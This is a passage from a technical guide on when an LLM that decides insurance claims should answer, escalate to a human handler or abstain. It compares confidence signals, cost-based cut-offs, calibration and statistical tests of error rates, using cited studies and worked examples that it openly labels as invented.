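The figure for log-probability is weaker than it looks, because the paper's coverage and error rates imply that about 55% of all the answers were wrong, so withholding answers at random would also have scored about 55%. For the two Qwen models on PopQA, log-probability did slightly worse than random. On TriviaQA, Qwen2.5-7B answered 72.7% of the questions. The figures imply that about 38% of those answers were wrong with log-probability and about 22% with semantic entropy, compared with about 40% if the model had answered every question.

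Gabriel and Wang's first-token score performed as well as semantic agreement on similar questions, but their models wrote no reasoning trace. The difference between the two studies' results is consistent with the effect of answer conditioning, although the studies also used different scores. Neither study gave the models documents to consult, so the signals could rank differently for an insurer that supplies the whole policy.

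### What happens when the model changes

A signal that works on one version of a model may not work on the next. Zhang and colleagues trained each model further with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, and accuracy rose by 2.4 to 5.9 percentage points in all nine settings. In most tests of the two Qwen models, how well the model's own signals ranked answers changed only modestly. For Llama-3.1-8B, however, the AUROC of log-probability, P(True) and semantic entropy often fell a lot. The activation classifier stayed fairly stable, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to refitting it on each new version of the model.

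For Llama on TriviaQA, at 73.9% coverage, training raised the error rate among answered cases from 7.1% to 9.7% when semantic entropy was used to select which questions to answer, even though the model had become more accurate. With the refitted classifier, the error rate fell from 8.2% to 6.0%. Such an increase was unusual for semantic entropy. Training lowered the error rate in 81 of 90 comparisons that used either semantic entropy or the classifier, because the gain in accuracy generally outweighed the poorer ranking.

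An insurer that updates its model should therefore expect to refit any activation classifier. It can reuse the labelled claims, but it has to run the new model on them and grade its answers. If the insurer uses a hosted model and can't see the activations, it can still remeasure the other signals.

### Stated confidence after reasoning

Reasoning seems to help stated confidence more than it helps token probabilities. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with counterparts that don't use extended reasoning, on six question sets. Each model worked out an answer, assessed its confidence, and chose one of ten levels from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain". In 33 of the 36 settings, the reasoning model did better on all three measures of confidence: calibration error, AUROC, and the Brier score, which is the average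 squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong.

The improvement in calibration was sometimes much larger than the improvement in ranking. On TriviaQA, the calibration error fell from 0.129 for Qwen2.5-32B to 0.042 for a reasoning model built on it, but the AUROC rose only from 0.769 to 0.782. This would be more useful to a handler who reads the confidence score than to a rule that compares it with a cut-off. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, a difficult multiple-choice set, no reasoning model's AUROC exceeded 0.6. The count of 33 also needs some caution, because the paper's tables give identical results in every column for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3, which looks like a copying error.

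In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) varied the length of the reasoning in a single model, DeepSeek-R1-32B. Without reasoning, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. The AUROC rose to 0.80 with 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning and to 0.88 with longer traces. On questions that only required recall, longer reasoning improved the stated confidence without making the answers more accurate.

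To find out where the confidence came from, Podolak and Verma gave another model, GPT-4o-mini, only the trace and had it predict the answer. With traces of about 3,400 tokens, GPT-4o-mini's uncertainty identified wrong answers almost as well as DeepSeek's own stated confidence (AUROC 0.841 against 0.851). They conclude that stated confidence mostly summarises the alternatives that appear in the trace. If so, the exclusion for slow leaks is unlikely to lower the model's stated confidence when the trace never mentions it.

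At about 220 tokens per question, semantic entropy still ranked answers better than stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.88 compared with 0.72. But the two AUROCs describe different sets of answers. The entropy came from ten short samples without reasoning, whose most common answer was right only 37% of the time, while the single reasoned answer was right 55% of the time. The study used only 270 questions, so small differences mean little. Chegini and colleagues also found that stated confidence can fail completely at strict cut-offs.

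### Letting the model abstain by itself

The insurer could leave the decision to the model with an instruction such as "If you are less than 90% sure, reply 'refer'". This needs no extra calls or log-probabilities, but it works only if the model acts on its own confidence and applies the stated 90% threshold.

There is good evidence that models act on their confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o 1,000 multiple-choice questions, recorded the probability of each chosen option, and then repeated the questions with an added option to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its earlier confidence predicted its abstentions much better than question difficulty did. They also added a pattern associated with high or low confidence to the activations of Gemma 3 27B. The model abstained 7.0% of the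 time at the strongest push towards high confidence and 66.5% at the strongest push towards low.

However, this control improved accuracy only slightly. As Gemma's coverage fell from 93% to 33.5%, accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 53.7% to 59.2%. A model can act consistently on its confidence and still give many wrong answers if its confidence is a poor guide to correctness.

Models follow stated cut-offs loosely or not at all. GPT-4o abstained more often as Kumaran and colleagues raised the cut-off, but at 80% confidence it was as likely to abstain as to answer when the cut-off was only about 46%. Moon tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated cut-off of 75%, adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With this line in place, raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% lowered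 the rate by only 0.8 percentage points.

The 91% alone could mislead an auditor into thinking that the models were following a cautious rule. Moon's study includes a better test, which doesn't require correct answers. If a model declines a question at a cut-off of 50%, it should not answer the same question at 90%. Without the added line, the models were inconsistent in this way on 13.5% of questions on average, and one model was inconsistent on 40%.

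Penalties don't work much better. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told models that a right answer earned one point, abstaining earned none, and a wrong answer cost λ points. The best policy is to answer only when

confidence ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

At a penalty of 10, this cut-off is 0.91. The models, which included GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash, still answered almost every question at a penalty of 100. Wang and colleagues then applied the formula outside the model, to its stated confidence. On a very hard set of questions with penalties of 10 or more, this raised the average score of each of the ten models listed. But all ten still scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. An external cut-off can enforce the rule, but it can't correct confidence that is far too high.

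More elaborate instructions have worked better. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) combined stated confidence, payoffs for answering and abstaining, and principles such as not making assumptions without evidence. They measured the share of wrong answers a model withheld minus the share of right answers it withheld. Averaged over three models, their prompt improved this difference by 28.7% compared with a cut-off on stated confidence at the same coverage. For GPT-5 mini, though, the cut-off did better, with errors on 32.3% of answered questions compared with 35.5% for the prompt. A plain instruction to reply "I don't know" when uncertain made Llama-3-8B decline all but 0.2% of the questions.

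Training a model to abstain makes coverage hard to adjust. Zhang and colleagues tested TruthRL, which rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and gives abstention a reward in between. When the trained model abstained, the original model's answer would have been wrong 84.3% of the time, about the same as with semantic entropy. Changing the reward for abstention moved coverage by less than five percentage points in eight of nine settings. Moon trained a model to follow stated cut-offs, and with a cut-off of 75% it answered about 1% of questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the share answered to more than 93%.

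The insurer therefore has good reason to keep the cut-off in its own software. It can still escalate a claim whenever the model replies "refer". But that reply contains no answer to score, so lowering the cut-off later won't recover claims the model referred unnecessarily.

### A two-stage design

Running the model 11 times on every claim takes a lot of compute, and many claims may not need it. The insurer can use the log-probability score to sort claims into three bands and rerun the model only on the uncertain claims. Suppose it tests this on 1,000 labelled claims and the model gets 880 right. The numbers and cut-offs are invented.

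| First score | Claims | Wrong answers | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or higher | 600 | 24 | release |
| From 0.60 to below 0.95 | 300 | 51 | run ten more times |
| Below 0.60 | 100 | 45 | escalate |

In the middle band, the system releases the original answer if at least nine of the ten new runs agree with it. Suppose 190 of the 249 correct answers and 14 of the 51 wrong ones pass this test. The system then releases 600 + 190 + 14 = 804 answers, of which 24 + 14 = 38 are wrong. The other 196 claims go to handlers.

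| Rule | Coverage | Error rate among answered cases | Model runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release only the top band | 60% | 4.0% | 1,000 |
| Release the top and middle bands | 90% | 8.3% | 1,000 |
| Two stages | 80.4% | 4.7% | 4,000 |

The extra 3,000 runs let the insurer answer 204 more claims than if it answered only those in the top band, while raising the error rate by only 0.7 percentage points. It can use fewer runs by stopping as soon as two new runs disagree with the original answer, since nine matches are then impossible.

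The insurer should also compare this design with a single lower cut-off that gives the same coverage. Choosing 204 claims from the middle band at random would release about 35 wrong answers, for an overall error rate of 7.3%. The log-probability score should do better than random within the band, and if the lower cut-off released only 15 or 16 wrong answers from it, the additional runs would hardly be worth doing. If the score did no better than random, as in some of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the bands would mean little, and P(True) or an activation classifier would be a better choice for the first stage.

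*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* gives little reason to weight each run's vote by its confidence. The study tested 280 combinations of weighting method, model and question set, and none beat a plain majority vote once the analysis allowed for the number of tests.

### Errors that score high

Of the 38 wrong answers in the example, 24 scored at least 0.95 and never reached the second stage. Even if the repeated runs had caught every error in the middle band, the system would have released 24 wrong answers out of 790, an error rate of 3.0%. A better second stage can lower this rate only by letting more correct answers through.

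Repeating the top band as well would add 6,000 runs and might find few of those 24 errors. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied errors that a model repeats every time. They generated 15 further answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the original wrong answer. They tested how well signals separated correct answers from self-consistent errors and, separately, from other errors. The table gives AUROCs for Llama-3.1-8B on a set of science questions.

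| Signal | Errors that vary between runs | Errors repeated in every run |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Activation classifier | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Activation classifiers on two models | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Among the signals that needed no training, semantic entropy was the best at detecting errors that vary between runs, but it did no better than chance on errors that repeat. Token probability was also much weaker on repeated errors, so they can pass both stages of the insurer's design. The insurer therefore shouldn't assume that ten more runs would catch the same share of errors in the top band as in the middle one.

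Better models don't necessarily solve this problem. The larger models in the study made fewer errors that varied from one answer to the next, but about as many repeated errors, or slightly more. Reasoning has a similar effect. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* compared Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, using eight answers per question. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the 8-billion-parameter model on a ten-option test, the probability of a match rose from 0.60 to 0.75. Reasoning also reduced the average share of questions on which fewer than half the answers were right, from 36.9% to 13.6%. It left fewer errors, but asking the same question repeatedly is less likely to expose those that remain.

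A different model can help because it often makes different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error every time. Tan and colleagues pass the question and the first model's answer through a second model and train a classifier on the second model's activations. They then take a weighted average of the two classifiers' scores, with the weight chosen on separate data. The second model reads the answer without generating any text, so this takes much less compute than generating ten new traces. In tests on another model's answers, large second models helped more than small ones.

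The insurer could run this check on every claim in the top band, together with the external checks that need no model. If the model misreads a policy's start date the same way every time, ten more runs will repeat the mistake with high confidence, but comparing the date with the one in the insurer's database will catch it.

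## Setting the cut-offs for answering, escalating and abstaining

The two-stage design released claims that scored at least 0.95 and escalated those below 0.60, but both numbers were invented. An insurer can derive its own cut-offs from the costs of a wrong answer, a review and an unanswered claim. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, worked out the theory for machines that read printed characters. Chow gave a weight to each type of error, to rejection and to correct recognition, and looked for the system with the lowest expected loss.

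### The rule for answering or withholding

Let p be the probability that the model's answer is correct. Under the points system that Wang and colleagues used, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for none and a penalty of k for a wrong one, answering earns on average

p − k(1 − p)

This is above 0, and so better than not answering, when

p > k / (1 + k)

Jurayj and colleagues scored their models at three penalties. With no penalty, the model should always guess. With a penalty of 1, which they call "Jeopardy odds", it should answer only if p is above 0.5. With a penalty of 20, p must be above 20/21, or about 0.952. The 0.95 cut-off that improved their models' totals at a penalty of 1 is much stricter than the 0.5 the formula would require if the models' confidence were a true probability of being correct.

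The same rule works with costs. If a wrong answer costs L and withholding an answer costs w, the system should answer when L(1 − p) is less than w:

p > 1 − w / L

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that this is the only cut-off that minimises expected cost if the probabilities are accurate. The probabilities don't have to be accurate everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a withholding cost of 0.2, relative to 1 for an error. The cut-off is then 0.8, so the decision is the same whether p is 0.88 or 0.96.

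### A reviewer who makes mistakes

Suppose a wrong answer costs the insurer 100, a review costs 5 in a handler's time, and handlers decide 4% of claims wrongly. Escalating a claim then costs 5 + 0.04 × 100 = 9 on average. Answering costs 100(1 − p), which is less than 9 when p is above 0.91. With a review cost of r and a reviewer error rate of e, the general rule is

p > 1 − e − r / L

The cut-off would be 0.95 if the handler never erred, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju assume by counting the human's decision as correct. It would be 0.85 if the handler erred in 10% of cases. However much a wrong answer costs, the cut-off can't rise above 1 − e, where e is the handler's error rate. For a handler who errs in 4% of cases, that limit is 0.96. If the model's answer has a 0.97 chance of being right, sending the claim to that handler makes an error more likely.

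Costs can also differ between claims. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a rejection cost that varies from case to case, and the insurer can vary L in the same way. The cut-off is 0.86 for a small claim where an error costs 50, and 0.955 for a large one where it costs 1,000. If wrongly rejecting a valid claim does more damage than wrongly paying an invalid one, "excluded" also needs a higher cut-off than "covered". That would be one reason to send potential rejections to experienced handlers, as Allianz does for food spoilage claims.

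### When a second cut-off makes sense

Suppose the insurer can also abstain by returning the claim undecided and asking the customer for more documents, at a cost of 15 in delay and correspondence. If this cost and the escalation cost of 9 are the same for every claim, the insurer should never abstain. If abstention cost 6 instead, the insurer should never escalate, and should answer whenever p is above 0.94. Only the cost of answering depends on p, so one cut-off separates answering from whichever alternative is cheaper.

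A second cut-off becomes useful if handlers do worse on claims where the model is unsure. This is plausible, because a missing plumber's report makes a claim difficult for both. None of the studies discussed here measures it, however. Suppose a handler's error rate is 2% plus a fifth of the model's chance of being wrong:

e(p) = 0.02 + 0.2(1 − p)

cost of escalating = 5 + 100 × e(p) = 7 + 20(1 − p)

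Answering is cheaper than escalating when 100(1 − p) < 7 + 20(1 − p), so when p is above about 0.91. Escalating is cheaper than abstaining when 7 + 20(1 − p) < 15, so when p is above 0.60. The system should therefore answer above 0.91, escalate between 0.60 and 0.91, and abstain below 0.60, where handlers would get more than 10% of claims wrong. The insurer can check whether its own handlers make more errors as p falls by having them decide some labelled claims from each score band. If their error rate is about the same in every band, the insurer doesn't need the second cut-off.

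### A daily review limit

The other reason to use all three actions is that there may not be enough handlers. Suppose 1,000 claims arrive each day, and escalating any claim costs 9 while abstaining on it costs 15. The last column shows how much escalating a claim saves compared with the cheaper of answering and abstaining.

| Probability correct | Claims | Cost of answering | Cost of escalating | Cost of abstaining | Saved by a review |
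|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 700 | 2 | 9 | 15 | nothing |
| 0.88 | 120 | 12 | 9 | 15 | 3 |
| 0.70 | 100 | 30 | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| 0.50 | 80 | 50 | 9 | 15 | 6 |

With enough handlers, the insurer would escalate the lower 300 claims, at a total daily cost of 4,100. If handlers can review only 100 claims a day, the system should answer the 120 claims at 0.88 itself, because answering costs 12 per claim and abstaining costs 15. Handlers should review 100 of the 180 claims below 0.88, and the system has to abstain on the other 80. This raises the total to 4,940. If handlers instead reviewed 100 of the claims at 0.88, which are closest to the original cut-off, the total would be 5,240. The limit also lowers the cut-off for answering from 0.91 to 0.85, because the alternative for a borderline claim is now abstention rather than escalation.

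A review saves 6 in both groups, so the limit alone doesn't determine which of the 180 claims the handlers should get. A small difference in handler error rates between the groups would decide it. If handlers are wrong on 8% of the claims at 0.50, a review there costs 13 and saves 2, so they should take the claims at 0.70. Claims in a middle band then go to review, and the model abstains on those below it.

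If the insurer has to decide every claim, there is no middle band. The handlers should take the claims with the lowest probabilities, the 80 at 0.50 and 20 of those at 0.70. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends limiting how many answers are withheld when nobody can set a penalty for withholding one but the people who process withheld cases are the bottleneck. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, prove that a fixed penalty for withholding, a maximum error rate and a minimum coverage all lead to the same kind of rule. The rule uses one cut-off on the expected loss from an error, and sometimes a random choice among cases exactly at the cut-off, such as the 20 claims out of 100 here.

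A fixed cut-off won't send exactly 100 claims to handlers every day. In *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested a moving cut-off for a related decision, where the model answers again with reasoning if its score is low. After a warm-up of 20 questions, they set the cut-off at a chosen percentile of all the scores so far. An insurer could use the 10th percentile to escalate about 10% of claims. But if 3,000 claims arrived in a day after a storm, that would be about 300 escalations. To escalate only 100, the insurer would have to lower the percentile, and the system would then release answers that it would have escalated the week before.

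### Why a raw score can't be used as p

In these formulas, p is the probability that the answer is correct, which a token probability doesn't measure. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule does not give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju work out what happens when every estimate is too high by the same amount. If scores are 0.08 too high, a cut-off of 0.91 releases answers whose true probability of being correct is as low as 0.83. At 0.83, answering costs 17 on average, while escalating costs 9. Small errors matter much less, since releasing an answer with a true probability of 0.90 costs 10 on average, only 1 more than escalating.

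The insurer can correct the problem in two ways, both of which need labelled claims. It can map each score to the share of correct answers observed at that score, then apply the formula to that share. Or it can keep the original scores, try several cut-offs, and choose the one with the lowest measured cost. The example below uses 1,000 invented claims, all scored after reasoning, with the same costs of 100 for a wrong answer and 9 for an escalation.

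| Score | Claims | Wrong answers | Observed accuracy | Cost if released | Cost if escalated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 or higher | 400 | 8 | 98% | 800 | 3,600 |
| From 0.99 to below 0.999 | 250 | 15 | 94% | 1,500 | 2,250 |
| From 0.91 to below 0.99 | 150 | 21 | 86% | 2,100 | 1,350 |
| From 0.80 to below 0.91 | 120 | 30 | 75% | 3,000 | 1,080 |
| Below 0.80 | 80 | 44 | 45% | 4,400 | 720 |

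To measure the cost of a cut-off, the team adds the release costs above it to the escalation costs below it.

| Cut-off on the raw score | Coverage | Error rate among answered cases | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 40% | 2.0% | 6,200 |
| 0.99 | 65% | 3.5% | 5,450 |
| 0.91 | 80% | 5.5% | 6,200 |
| 0.80 | 92% | 8.0% | 8,120 |
| none | 100% | 11.8% | 11,800 |

Applying the 0.91 cut-off to the raw scores would cost the team 6,200, while a cut-off of 0.99 would cost 5,450. Mapping the scores to measured accuracy also leads to 0.99, because answers that score from 0.99 to 0.999 are right 94% of the time, which is above 0.91, and those in the next band down are right only 86% of the time.

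Searching for the cut-off with the lowest total loss is simpler, and it works with any score that ranks answers reasonably well, including one that isn't between 0 and 1. Mapping scores to probabilities is more useful when errors are more serious for some claims than for others, since the team can compare each claim's probability with a cut-off set for that claim. A common mapping method is isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never falls as the score rises. If a higher band of scores has a lower accuracy than the one below it, the method merges the two and gives both their combined accuracy.

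The mapping has to be fitted to answers marked correct or incorrect. *Confidence-Guided Stepwise Model Routing for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) uses a mapping fitted without those marks to decide when a small model should pass the next reasoning step to a larger one. It fits two overlapping bell curves to the small model's scores and calculates the probability that a score belongs to the curve centred on higher scores. That can be enough for choosing between models, but an answer whose score belongs to that curve can still be wrong.

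Either method can go wrong if the team has few labelled claims. The 94% in the second band comes from 250 claims and has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, so the true figure could be close to 91%. The chosen cut-off will also tend to cost less on these claims than on new ones, so the team has to test it on a separate validation set. A single mapping may also be wrong for some types of answer. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* proposes a separate cut-off for each class, so the insurer would have one for "covered" and another for "excluded".

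### Scoring confidence by the decisions it leads to

A team that hasn't settled its costs may still want to compare confidence scores. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Evaluating Large Language Model Confidence*, propose the Behavioral Alignment Score, which averages the result over every possible cut-off. For a cut-off t, a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t), which is the penalty that makes t the right cut-off. An answer with confidence s is released at every cut-off up to s. Averaged over cut-offs spread evenly from 0 to 1, it contributes

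s, if the answer is correct

s + ln(1 − s), if the answer is wrong

A wrong answer contributes −1.40 at a confidence of 0.9, −3.62 at 0.99 and −8.21 at 0.9999. A correct answer contributes at most 1. A system scores 0 if it always reports zero confidence, so a negative average is worse than never answering.

Wu and colleagues tested the stated confidence of 12 models, not their log-probabilities. All 12 had negative scores on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Llama 3.3 and a medium-sized Mistral model had almost the same results there on the two usual measures, calibration error (68.1% and 68.8%) and area under the risk–coverage curve (0.75 and 0.74). But Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26, because more of Llama's wrong answers had a confidence close to 1.

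Isotonic regression raised Llama's score from −2.97 to 0.02. This removed nearly all the harm from overconfidence, but a score of 0.02 is hardly better than never answering. Isotonic regression can't separate right answers from wrong ones that have the same raw confidence. Asking the model for three candidate answers with a probability for each raised Llama's score to −0.25 without labelled data.

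The average includes cut-offs the insurer would never use. Wu and colleagues allow for this with a version that gives some cut-offs more weight. An insurer that already knows its costs can skip the average and compare scores by total cost, as in the table above.

### How models weigh the costs themselves

Evidence suggests that models follow stated cut-offs loosely. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju studied which cut-off a model uses when nobody gives it one. Eight models predicted recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan or whether a guest cancelled a hotel booking. Each prompt included the accuracy of a simple prediction rule in similar cases. The model made its prediction and then chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers estimated the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

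This implicit cut-off was 53% for GPT-5-mini and 91% for GPT-5-nano. It was about 55% for Qwen3.5-9B and 81% for the much larger Qwen3.5-397B. For Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, it was above 100%, meaning that the fitted line predicted escalation more than half the time even at perfect accuracy. An insurer that replaces one model with another from the same family could therefore end up escalating far more or far fewer claims, even though its costs are the same.

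Telling the models how much worse an error is than an escalation helped most when they also reasoned. If an error is four times as bad as an escalation, the right cut-off is 75%. The table shows how often two models made the choice this cut-off requires. For GPT-5-mini, "less reasoning" means the lowest effort setting, since its reasoning can't be switched off completely.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
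|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning, no costs | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Less reasoning, costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning, no costs | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| More reasoning, costs stated | 78.8% | 87.1% |

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of taking the accuracy from the prompt and calculating the expected cost. It made almost no mistakes, even on a task left out of the training. When they removed the accuracy statement, the model generated its own accuracy figure, typically between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from it. At the same cost ratio of four, only 48% to 68% of its choices were right. The model could apply the cost rule but couldn't supply a reliable p, so the insurer still needs labelled claims to estimate one.

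That estimate may have to be made separately for each type of claim. GPT-5-mini's implied estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%. But on individual groups of cases, the estimate ranged from 38 points too low for loans to 27 points too high for toxic comments.

### Stopping before the trace is finished

The system can also stop work on a claim before the model finishes reasoning. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) train a small classifier on the model's activations to estimate, at every token, the probability that the final answer will be correct. The system stops when this estimate falls below the value of the fallback, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0. With the insurer's costs, passing the claim to a handler is worth 1 − 9/100 = 0.91.

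The researchers tested the method on mathematics problems with two models of about 4 and 7 billion parameters. On competition problems, the smaller model was right 16% of the time. When the system withheld 90% of its answers, 64% of the rest were right, compared with 34% for the best alternative method. For the larger model, the figures were 91% and 75%. On average, the system stopped in the first half of the trace. The alternatives decided either before the trace began or after its first 20 or 100 tokens, so the comparison doesn't show whether stopping early is more accurate than scoring a finished answer.

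Using 0.91 as the stopping point could be a mistake. Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 0.88, and the finished trace is equally likely to raise it to 0.99 or lower it to 0.77. The system would stop immediately and escalate, at a cost of 9. If it waited, it could answer at 0.99 for a cost of 1 and escalate at 0.77 for a cost of 9, an average of 5. Davidov and colleagues call this gain the "option value of waiting". They prove that their rule is at least as good as a single check later in the trace if an estimate that has fallen below the fallback's value can't recover by the time of that check. An insurer should therefore choose the stopping point with the lowest measured cost on labelled traces, including the cost of computation, which is probably small compared with that of a handler's time.

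### What the reviewer sees

The 4% handler error rate applies only to the conditions in which the insurer measured it. Handlers who see the model's answer and score may work faster, but they may also accept wrong answers they would have caught on their own. Davidov and colleagues mention a related risk, that users may assume a model will always abstain when uncertain, but they don't test it. None of the other studies discussed here tests whether a displayed score sways a reviewer, so the insurer would have to test this itself.

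The effect could be large enough to move the cut-off. With the 0.99 cut-off in the example above, 350 claims go to handlers, and the model is wrong on 95 of them. Suppose handlers who see the model's answer get 1% of claims wrong when the model is right and 20% when it is wrong. They would make about 22 errors (6.2%), compared with 14 at the original 4% rate. Escalation would then cost 11.2, and the cut-off on p would fall from 0.91 to about 0.89.

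A raw score is particularly misleading on an escalated claim. A handler who reads "0.98" may take the answer as nearly certain, although the model is right on only 86% of claims in that band. If the insurer shows a number, it should show the mapped score. It could also hide the model's answer until the handler has recorded a decision, then show it and ask for a second look if the two differ.

To test these choices, the insurer can randomly assign labelled claims to handlers with and without the score on screen, and record how long each review takes. It should count handler errors separately for claims the model got right and claims it got wrong. The overall error rate could stay at 4% even if handlers miss more of the model's mistakes, because they may make fewer of their own on the other claims.

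## Testing the cut-offs on representative cases

The insurer chose its 0.99 cut-off using 1,000 labelled claims, where coverage was 65% and the error rate among answered cases was 3.5%. It now has to test the cut-off on claims it didn't use to choose it. Suppose the insurer decides beforehand to accept an error rate of at most 5% among answered cases.

### From the live population to a test result

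The team starts by listing the products, regions, languages and submission methods of the claims the running system will receive. These claims are the live population. They include awkward files, such as those with missing reports or illegible scans, unless something removes them before they reach the model.

The test claims should be a random sample from this population. Closed claims are the easiest to collect, but complicated claims take longer to close, so a sample of recently closed claims contains too few complicated ones. Sampling by arrival date avoids this, as long as the team waits for the slow claims to close. The sample should also cover a full year, because a July sample contains hardly any claims for frozen pipes.

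Handlers then label each claim without seeing the model's answer, trace or score, since any of these could sway them. Suppose there are two possible labels, handlers label 4% of claims wrongly, the model is wrong on 1%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The handlers' labels will then differ from the model's answers on about 5% of claims, so the model's error rate will appear to be 5% instead of 1%. Re-examining only the disagreements doesn't solve this, because it misses every claim that the handler and the model both got wrong. It is safer to have two handlers label every claim separately and a third decide where they differ, before anyone compares the labels with the model's answers.

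The team chooses the cut-off on one part of the labelled claims, then freezes the whole system, including the cut-off, model version, prompt, reasoning setting, answer extraction and score formula, and tests it once on the other part. The test report gives coverage and the error rate among answered cases, with an upper limit on the true error rate. The team includes claims without a valid score in the denominator for coverage, because handlers have to decide them. Gabriel and Wang also recommend reporting coverage and error rates at several cut-offs, which is useful to an auditor if the report marks the cut-off the team fixed in advance.

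### How many answered cases a test needs

For each test claim, the system withholds the answer, releases a correct one or releases a wrong one. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) proves that, given the number of released answers, the number of wrong ones follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in that many tosses of a biased coin. The upper limit therefore depends on how many claims the system answered, not how many the handlers labelled.

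If k of n released answers are wrong, the limit b is the solution of

Σⱼ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, for j = 0 to k

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j answers out of n. In words, if the true error rate were b, a sample with k or fewer errors would occur with probability δ. At 95% confidence, δ is 0.05. With no errors, the equation reduces to the earlier (1 − b)ⁿ = δ, and 300 answers give a limit of about 1%. With 5 errors in 500, it is about 2.1%, roughly double the 1% that the team measured.

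The table gives the limit for samples in which exactly 1% of the answers are wrong. The last column shows how many labelled claims the team needs at 60% coverage.

| Answered cases | Errors | Upper limit at 95% confidence | Labelled cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 4.7% | about 167 |
| 500 | 5 | 2.1% | about 833 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.7% | about 1,667 |
| 2,000 | 20 | 1.45% | about 3,333 |

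Once the cut-off is fixed, the labels of withheld claims don't affect the limit, and measuring coverage requires no labels. A team with little handler time can therefore run the frozen system on 833 claims and get labels for only the 500 that it answers. The team should still give the handlers some withheld claims, so that they can't infer that the model was confident about every file they see.

Some software uses the normal approximation instead, which adds 1.645 standard errors to the measured error rate. For 5 errors in 500 answers, this gives an upper limit of 1.7%, which is too low. For no errors, it gives 0%, however few answers were tested. *SIFT* (2026), which estimates error rates for a method that checks reasoning traces, notes that the exact binomial limit holds at any sample size. A result based on the normal approximation should carry a warning that it holds only for large samples.

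A rule that is good enough can also fail a test. Suppose the true error rate at the insurer's cut-off is 3.5%. With 1,000 test claims, the system answers about 650, and the upper limit falls below 5% only about half the time. With 2,000 test claims and 1,300 answers, the upper limit falls below 5% about 80% of the time. The insurer therefore labels 2,000 new claims. The system answers 1,300 and gets 48 wrong. The error rate is 3.7% with an upper limit of 4.7%, so the cut-off passes.

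### Why trying many cut-offs breaks the bound

If a cut-off's true error rate is above 5%, a single test will wrongly pass it at most 5% of the time. Suppose the team tries 20 cut-offs on the same claims, all with true error rates just above 5%, and keeps any that passes. If the results were independent, at least one would pass about 64% of the time. They aren't independent, because every claim that clears a strict cut-off also clears a looser one, so the real figure is lower, though it can still be well above 5%.

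The same problem arises when a cut-off fails and the team raises it slightly and retests it on the same claims. Once the team has seen the results, those claims are development data, and a second test needs new claims.

Alternatively, the team can account for the extra attempts in advance by dividing δ by the number of cut-offs, which is called a Bonferroni correction. With 20 cut-offs, each has to pass at δ = 0.0025. The team then needs 597 answered cases with no errors, instead of 299, to show that the error rate is below 1%.

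Bourigault, Ji and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches in *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning*. They had a language model answer mathematics problems and translated the answers into Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. Their system released an answer only if the proofs covered enough of the model's sampled solutions. They wanted an error rate of at most 15% and had 125 combinations of cut-offs to choose from. They repeated the procedure on 20 random divisions of the data.

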